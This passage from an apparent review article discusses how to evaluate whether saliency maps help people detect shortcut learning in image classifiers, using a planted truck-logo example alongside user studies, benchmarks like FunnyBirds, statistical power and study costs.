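The most striking results are in the columns for other classes. The images there did not have the cue and did not belong to the class that had it in training, yet for the 3D shapes the software could almost always detect from the map that the model had learned a shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues write that they found no obvious sign in those maps that a person could use. They did not test this on participants, so their claim is plausible but unproven.

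Their result fits the low similarity that Adebayo and colleagues measured between the two models' maps of ordinary images. It doesn't contradict the study with 200 people, who had no way to learn what such a difference meant. The software learned it from 140 labelled models with the same planted cue as the models in the test. A developer who had never thought of the logo couldn't train those models, so the method is closer to confirming a suspected shortcut than discovering an unknown one. The score also indicates only that a shortcut exists, not what it is.

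Cardozo and colleagues also object to the measures Adebayo and colleagues used. They built an ideal saliency method that always marked the right place and another that produced pure noise. Known-cue detection was 1.00 for the ideal method and 0.97 for the noise, so the measure hardly distinguished them. Adebayo and colleagues, however, report a similarity close to zero between two images of random noise. The result must depend heavily on the kind of images and how the maps are scaled, which is a good reason to include random maps in any such comparison.

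### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the blinded comparison of normal and spurious models with the newest explanation methods. The closest recent study, by Müller and Klausing, used a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. As an explanation of each answer, 59 participants saw five other images that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If all five had the same background as the original photo, the explanation implied that the AI had used the background, whereas varied backgrounds implied that it had ignored them. The researchers varied three relevant features in the same way: the person's distance from the tracks, the direction they faced, and what they were doing.

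Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100. They sensibly rated it higher when the distance stayed the same (60.1) than when it varied (48.5). They should have rated it higher when the background varied, but the ratings did not differ significantly (53.6 when it varied and 55.0 when it stayed the same). Of the 59 participants, 40 showed little preference either way, 14 preferred a constant background and only five preferred a varied one. When the distance varied, participants even rated the AI higher if the background stayed the same.

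The instructions had warned participants that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on other images, and the repeated backgrounds were easy to see. Müller and Klausing suggest that people answered a simpler question, which features matter for danger, and ignored the background because it doesn't affect danger. If so, five trucks with the same logo might not worry even a viewer who noticed the logo. The study is limited because the AI was simulated, the participants were not experts, and they were asked to rate performance, not to look for a shortcut. Müller and Klausing also describe an earlier experiment, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), in which participants again preferred images that closely matched the original scene. They rated a reasonable generalisation, such as people doing different things on the tracks, as low as a consistent mistake.

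Other recent user studies set easier tasks. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), the instructions told participants about wolves and snow and asked them to mark spurious concepts. For one of the models, the researchers had deliberately added some of the candidate concepts to the list. *DEXTER* (2025) explains classifiers with generated images and text, and 100 people judged how well its images matched what the classifier responded to. *ConEx* (2026) tested whether 58 people could recognise a highlighted concept and match it with one of five candidates. Success at these tasks doesn't show that someone would notice an unexpected logo.

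Much of the newer work automates the search. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses an AI agent that proposes attributes a model might rely on, writes code to test them, and revises its list after each experiment. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) looks for spurious attributes in a model's internal representations without labels for them. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) collects patterns that recur across many explanations and leaves people to judge them. This method revealed that one model used laughter to predict applause.

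Software that finds a cue still needs a way to decide whether the cue is spurious. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) argues that relying on people to inspect explanations doesn't scale, and defines a spurious feature as one that the model relies on but that rarely appears with the class in unbiased data. The truck logo might not meet that definition, because half of the trucks on the street have it. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, the language model Gemini 3 Pro decides which concepts are relevant. Gemini might well accept a truck maker's logo as relevant to "truck", for the same reason a person would.

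## How to design an evaluation that a spurious cue cannot pass

An evaluation can detect reliance on the logo only if a classifier that relies on the logo and one that ignores it would get different results. Several common ways of judging saliency maps don't meet this condition, and the map of the catalogue truck would do well on them.

### Tests that the truck's map would pass

The simplest test is to ask people whether a map makes them trust the model. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each map made them trust the classification. The students saw plain gradient maps for small pictures of clothes (FMNIST) and photos from CIFAR-10. The maps came from networks with ordinary training, networks with adversarial training (which teaches a network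 to resist tiny changes designed to fool it), and networks that had adversarial training and also smoothed their internal feature maps.

| Network | Average trust rating | Accuracy on FMNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.02 | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Adversarial training | 3.08 | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Adversarial training and smoothing | 3.14 | 80.3% | 80.8% |

The students trusted the most accurate network's classifications least. They were not necessarily wrong, because adversarial training raised accuracy from about 5% to 54% on CIFAR-10 photos altered to fool the network. But the students saw neither figure and probably couldn't have worked out either from a map. Their comments suggest that they responded to clarity, and one praised a map that "better matches the object".

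Ratings like these are useful for designing an interface because they show which maps people find clear and are inclined to accept, but they can't show whether that trust is warranted. People would probably give a good rating to a map with a clean red patch on a truck's door. The study included no network with a known shortcut, and participants didn't have to predict what the networks would do.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared people's ratings of explanations with the decisions they made. Participants judged whether the fat content of a plate of food was above a certain percentage, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The AI explained its advice either with four similar plates or with a list of the ingredients it had recognised. People trusted it more with the ingredient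 lists (3.68 out of 5 against 3.44), and 63% preferred them. But when the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 48% of the time with the lists and 63% with the similar plates, although overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Anyone who chose between the two by trust would therefore have picked the explanation that made the AI's mistakes harder to catch.

Overlap scores such as the pointing game don't rely on people's opinions, but they count a map that highlights the truck's logo as a hit because the logo is on the truck. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) describe the opposite problem in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*. If a model recognises a baseball bat by the hitter and the glove, a faithful map highlights those instead of the bat and gets a low score.

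Low overlap doesn't prove that a model is bad, either. For *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) rendered six sets of traffic sign images with 82 kinds of sign. Three sets showed each sign where German traffic rules make it most likely, such as a wildlife warning against a rural background, and the other three used random backgrounds. The sets also differed in how much the camera angle varied.

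The researchers measured how much of a map's importance fell on the sign. For one network design and the KernelSHAP method, the share was 65.4% after training with random backgrounds and 63.3% after training with matching ones. Changing the task made a bigger difference. On triangular signs, the share was 58.3% for a network trained on all 82 kinds of sign and 65.7% for one trained only on triangular signs. The researchers suggest that a network that has to tell triangles from circles looks at the sign's outline against the background, which is a legitimate cue. With Grad-CAM, the share was sometimes higher after training with matching backgrounds than with random ones.

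The same datasets also show why test images from the training source are a poor safeguard. On test images with matching backgrounds, networks trained with matching backgrounds consistently beat those trained with random ones. The differences were tiny, often a few hundredths of a percentage point, because nearly all the networks were more than 99% accurate, but a developer who used only this test would choose the network that had learned the background. In the truck example, a developer would be much more tempted to choose a network that had learned the logo, since the logo rule alone scores 90% on catalogue photos.

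The background may be a valid feature for a classifier meant for German roads, because wildlife warning signs are deliberately placed on rural roads. Sielemann and colleagues don't conclude that the background is always a shortcut.

### Planting the logo and training a control model

A better evaluation starts with models whose shortcuts the researchers already know. No published study appears to combine every part of the design below, but most of the parts come from existing experiments.

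The researchers could start with street photos in which the maker's logo does not predict the label, then edit the logo onto the doors of 90% of the trucks and 10% of the cars. The logo should be one that people associate with trucks, and the door is a natural place for it.

A strong correlation in the training photos doesn't prove that the network relies on the logo. In an earlier dataset of dogs and birds, the background always matched the label, so the dataset's creators concluded that a correct map should mark only the background. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) reports that a network trained on these photos could also recognise the animals with no background at all.

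The researchers have to test whether the network relies on the logo by adding it to photos of cars and removing it from photos of trucks. They need both tests because the network may still answer "truck" without the logo if the load bed is visible. They should also paste a blank patch of the same size in the same place, to measure how often editing the photo alone changes the answer. If the logo changes the answer on 80% of car photos and the blank patch on 3%, the network relies on the logo.

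The control model trains on the same photos, with the logo on half the trucks and half the cars. Its training photos have to include the logo because, in the experiment with watermarked cats and dogs, the watermark received the most importance in networks trained without watermarks. The same tests should confirm that adding or removing the logo hardly changes the control model's answers. Training several models of each kind guards against one pair differing by chance.

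### What participants see

Each participant should see only one model's answers, for photos with and without the logo. Someone who saw both models side by side would start looking for the difference, but a developer with one classifier can't make that comparison. The study needs photos without the logo to test whether a developer whose own photos happen not to include it could discover from the maps that the model relies on it.

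Researchers should pick photos on which the shortcut model and the control model give the same answers, so that any difference between the two groups of participants has to come from the maps. In the husky experiment, each of the classifier's two mistakes was a clue that it relied on snow.

Some participants should see the model's answers without any map, because people can learn a lot from the answers alone. Buçinca and colleagues included such a group. People judged the plates correctly 46% of the time on their own, 68% with the AI's advice and 74% with advice and explanations. Without the advice-only group, the explanations would have seemed to add 28 points instead of 6.

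Other participants should see random maps, to measure how much people react to the mere presence of a map. People can easily dismiss a random blotch at the edge of a photo, so a real map taken from a different photo is a better comparison. It has the same colours and smoothness as the genuine maps but contains no information about the photo being shown.

All participants have to be blinded, so neither the instructions nor the questions should mention logos, backgrounds or shortcuts. At the end, the researchers can ask participants to describe in their own words what the model uses to make its predictions. The people who score these descriptions shouldn't know which model or map each participant saw, since it is easy to give too much credit to a vague remark about "the door".

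### Asking people to predict the model's answers

Before that last question, participants should decide whether they would approve the model for use on the street, and then predict its answers on new street photos without saliency maps. The decision comes first because a long series of predictions might make people suspicious.

The choice of photos determines whether the test can detect that a participant has missed the shortcut. Suppose the shortcut model always answers "truck" when it detects the logo and "car" otherwise. A participant who hasn't noticed this will expect it to name each vehicle correctly. On new catalogue photos, that expectation is right 90% of the time, so the participant seems to understand the model well. On the street photos, where half of the trucks and half of the cars have the logo, it is right only 50% of the time, while somebody who has found the shortcut can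 predict every answer. The street photos also expose false alarms. A participant who wrongly thinks that the control model follows the logo will predict only half of its answers correctly, if that model is always right. Splitting folds by source also helps, because only a change of source separates the logo from the label.

Buçinca and colleagues criticise prediction tests. In another of their experiments, people predicted the AI's answers about the plates instead of judging the food themselves. They trusted the AI more with the similar plates (3.55 against 3.40), the reverse of the result when people made their own decisions. They also predicted equally well with both kinds of explanation (64%), so the test did not reveal that one kind was better for catching mistakes. The researchers suspect that predicting forces people to study explanations they would otherwise skim.

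This objection is weaker for the truck classifier, because a developer who has to approve a classifier needs to know what it will do on the street, while people who use advice about food want to know about the food. The point about attention still holds, so a prediction test probably shows how much someone can learn from the maps by studying them carefully. Asking participants whether they would approve the classifier is closer to what a busy developer would do.

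Baer and colleagues used a prediction test in their experiment with highlighted curves, published in March 2026. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the simulated AI's answers for 20 more without feedback.

| Overlap between the highlighting and what the AI used | Correct predictions | Agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | – |
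| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

Guessing would give 50%. Understanding therefore seems to depend on the highlighting's accuracy, but not linearly. At 70% accuracy the highlighting was already almost useless, and lowering the accuracy further changed little. Nobody in the two lowest groups predicted more than 75% of the answers, although well over a third of them agreed that they understood the AI. The experiment had no group without highlighting, so it can't show whether the inaccurate highlighting misled people or just failed to help.

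People can predict a model's output without being able to say what the model uses. With perfect highlighting, 23 participants got at least 80% of the predictions right, but only 12 of them described the AI's rule correctly. Some of the others may have learned the rule without being able to state it. An evaluation of the truck maps should ask people both to predict the output and to describe the rule, because a developer who predicts well but can't name the logo won't know what to fix.

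The simulated AI always followed the right rule, so an accurate explanation of the AI was also an accurate guide to the task. The map of the catalogue truck, by contrast, accurately describes the classifier but is a poor guide to recognising trucks. Baer and colleagues suggest that a future study could vary the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately. One way to do this is to train both a shortcut model and a control model.

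### Counting rejections of both models

In a hypothetical evaluation, 70% of the participants who see the shortcut model's maps refuse to approve it, but so do 60% of those who see the control model's maps. The difference is only 10 percentage points, so the 70% refusal rate is weak evidence that the maps helped participants detect the shortcut.

| Shown with the answers | Reject the shortcut model | Reject the control model | Difference |
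|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own maps | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Maps from other photos | 55% | 55% | 0 points |
| No maps | 30% | 30% | 0 points |

A study without a control model would report that maps raised rejection of the shortcut model from 30% to 70%. But the maps from other photos raised it to 55%, so most of the increase comes from people becoming warier when they see any map at all. The maps' contribution to telling the models apart is

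$$(R_{\text{shortcut}} - R_{\text{control}})_{\text{maps}} - (R_{\text{shortcut}} - R_{\text{control}})_{\text{no maps}}$$

where $R$ is the share of participants who reject a model. Here it is 10 − 0 = 10 points. If people without maps had already rejected the shortcut model 10 points more often than the control, the maps would have added nothing.

A 10-point difference is also hard to establish. With 100 people in each group, the 95% interval around the difference between 70% and 60% runs from about −3 to 23 points. A study would need roughly 350 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. To show that the difference is larger with maps than without, it would need about 680 people in each of four groups. If the maps helped enough that people rejected the shortcut model 70% of the time and the control 40%, about 40 people per group would be enough to detect the difference.

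### Benchmarks with known reasoning

Before paying for participants, researchers can check whether a saliency method marks the parts of the input that the model used. Several benchmarks allow this check by controlling what the model can learn.

Zhou and colleagues take photos from two classes, keep each label with probability $r$ and otherwise swap it, then add a mark to each photo according to its new label. Without the mark, no model can expect an accuracy above $\max(r, 1-r)$. If $r$ is 0.5, the original content of the photos doesn't help predict the new labels, so any model that does much better than 50% on a large test set must use the mark. This is a stronger guarantee that the model uses the mark than adding and removing a logo gives, but it wouldn't suit a study with people, who would see half of the trucks labelled "car".

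Researchers trained 100 networks on photos of similar bird species, altered with watermarks, blur, noise, or changes in brightness or colour. About 70% of the networks were more than 95% accurate, so their maps should have put nearly all the importance on the altered region. None of the five saliency methods did so consistently. The best, SHAP, put an average of 69% there when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with about 40% for a random map. Maps also showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. If a classifier recognises a car by its missing logo, the map may therefore show nothing useful.

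Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" in which developers try a method on a model they know relies on a certain feature before using the method on a real model. For the truck classifier, the developer would first train a network that must use a logo on the door, then check whether the maps mark the logo. This test finds methods that miss a shortcut. Finding false alarms also requires a control model, as in the comparison by Adebayo and colleagues.

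The benchmark by Kim and colleagues covers models that combine several features. Its images contain a letter and up to two white boxes on a black background. The researchers choose the labels so that one network, for example, learns to use only the large box, and another learns to use the letter unless the small box is present. They confirm what each network learned by testing it on images that differ in a single feature. They call reasoning simple if it depends on one object and complex if it depends on several.

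A map counts as successful if more than half of its total importance lies on the right objects. When the reasoning was simple, most methods succeeded on average, but the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did not. Scores fell when irrelevant objects were also in the image. When the reasoning was complex, only one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, in one of five settings, succeeded on every combination of objects. Integrated gradients highlighted almost everything in the image, so its maps looked alike even for networks with quite different rules.

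A network might use the logo only when the background looks like a showroom. A test with a simple planted cue would give little evidence about whether a saliency map can reveal such a rule.

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth rendered 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Because they render the images themselves, they can leave out a beak without leaving a hole in the picture. The training images include birds with missing parts, so such images are not new to the network. They estimate each part's real importance by removing it and measuring the change in the network's score.

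*FunnyBirds* tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. The methods tended to find the important areas but were poor at ranking them by importance. Which method did best also depended on the network, so a result for one classifier may not hold for another. *FunnyBirds* tests only whether an explanation is faithful, since every part of a bird is valid evidence for its species. A method could do well on it and still produce the convincing map of the truck's logo.

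### Natural cues, realistic images and cost

One objection is that planted cues are easier to find than natural ones. A planted logo has the same size and sharpness in every photo, while real logos are tilted, dirty or half hidden. Blinded participants who find the planted logo might therefore still miss a real one, but if they can't find even the planted one, there is little reason to trust the maps with harder cases. Researchers can make the planted logo more like a real one by varying its size, angle and correlation with the label. Visibility alone may not be the main problem, though, because Zhou and colleagues found that SHAP with watermarks was the only case where maps marked more visible changes more strongly.

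Results from toy images may also fail to transfer to more realistic ones. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photos of baseball stadiums, every method's worst results fell far below the pass mark, even for simple reasoning. The black background had probably raised some methods' scores. For example, integrated gradients with a black baseline gives a black background no importance, whatever the network does. But Hesse and colleagues tried real backgrounds and textured birds and report that their results hardly changed. They score parts of the bird, so importance scattered over the background matters less. It seems that transfer depends partly on the measure.

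One answer is to use more realistic synthetic images. The traffic sign datasets use a pipeline that combines generated dirt and wear with physically correct lighting. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) evaluated this pipeline against a benchmark of real German signs. Hesse and colleagues recommend using controlled images alongside benchmarks of natural images. For the trucks, once the researchers know that people can find the planted logo, they could repeat the study with a model trained on the real catalogue.

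Human studies cost more than benchmarks, but participant payments can be modest. Baer and colleagues paid 200 people £3 each, £600 in total. At that rate, even the study with four groups of 680 people each would cost about £8,200, excluding platform fees and the researchers' time. Doctors or engineers would cost far more, and a study with only a few of them could detect only large effects.

Replacing participants with language models would be cheaper still. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with four language models that read explanations of text classifiers and predicted the classifiers' answers. For three of the four, explanations improved the predictions only slightly. On several datasets, a language model that saw only the task and the class names, with no examples or explanations, correctly predicted more than 70% of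 the answers. The classifier had got half of the test items wrong, so a model that classified every item correctly would have matched only 50% of its answers. To reach 70%, the language model must have made at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

The researchers suspect that the language models mostly solved the task without making much use of the explanations. Replacing the class names with labels like "Class_1" was meant to prevent this, but it created another loophole. An explanation that merely revealed the hidden class's name outperformed every real method.

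A language model in the truck study could make the same error by recognising a truck and predicting "truck". Street photos of cars with the logo and trucks without it would expose this, because the classifier mislabels them and the right label is therefore the wrong prediction. Poché and colleagues similarly recommend including more of the classifier's errors, several language models, and a comparison with an explanation that only leaks the label. They tested text, using models with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models may do better. Even then, a good prediction by a language model wouldn't show that a person would notice the logo. Language models could help researchers find faults in a study before they recruit anyone, but researchers would still need to test people to learn whether a map highlighting a truck's door reassures them.
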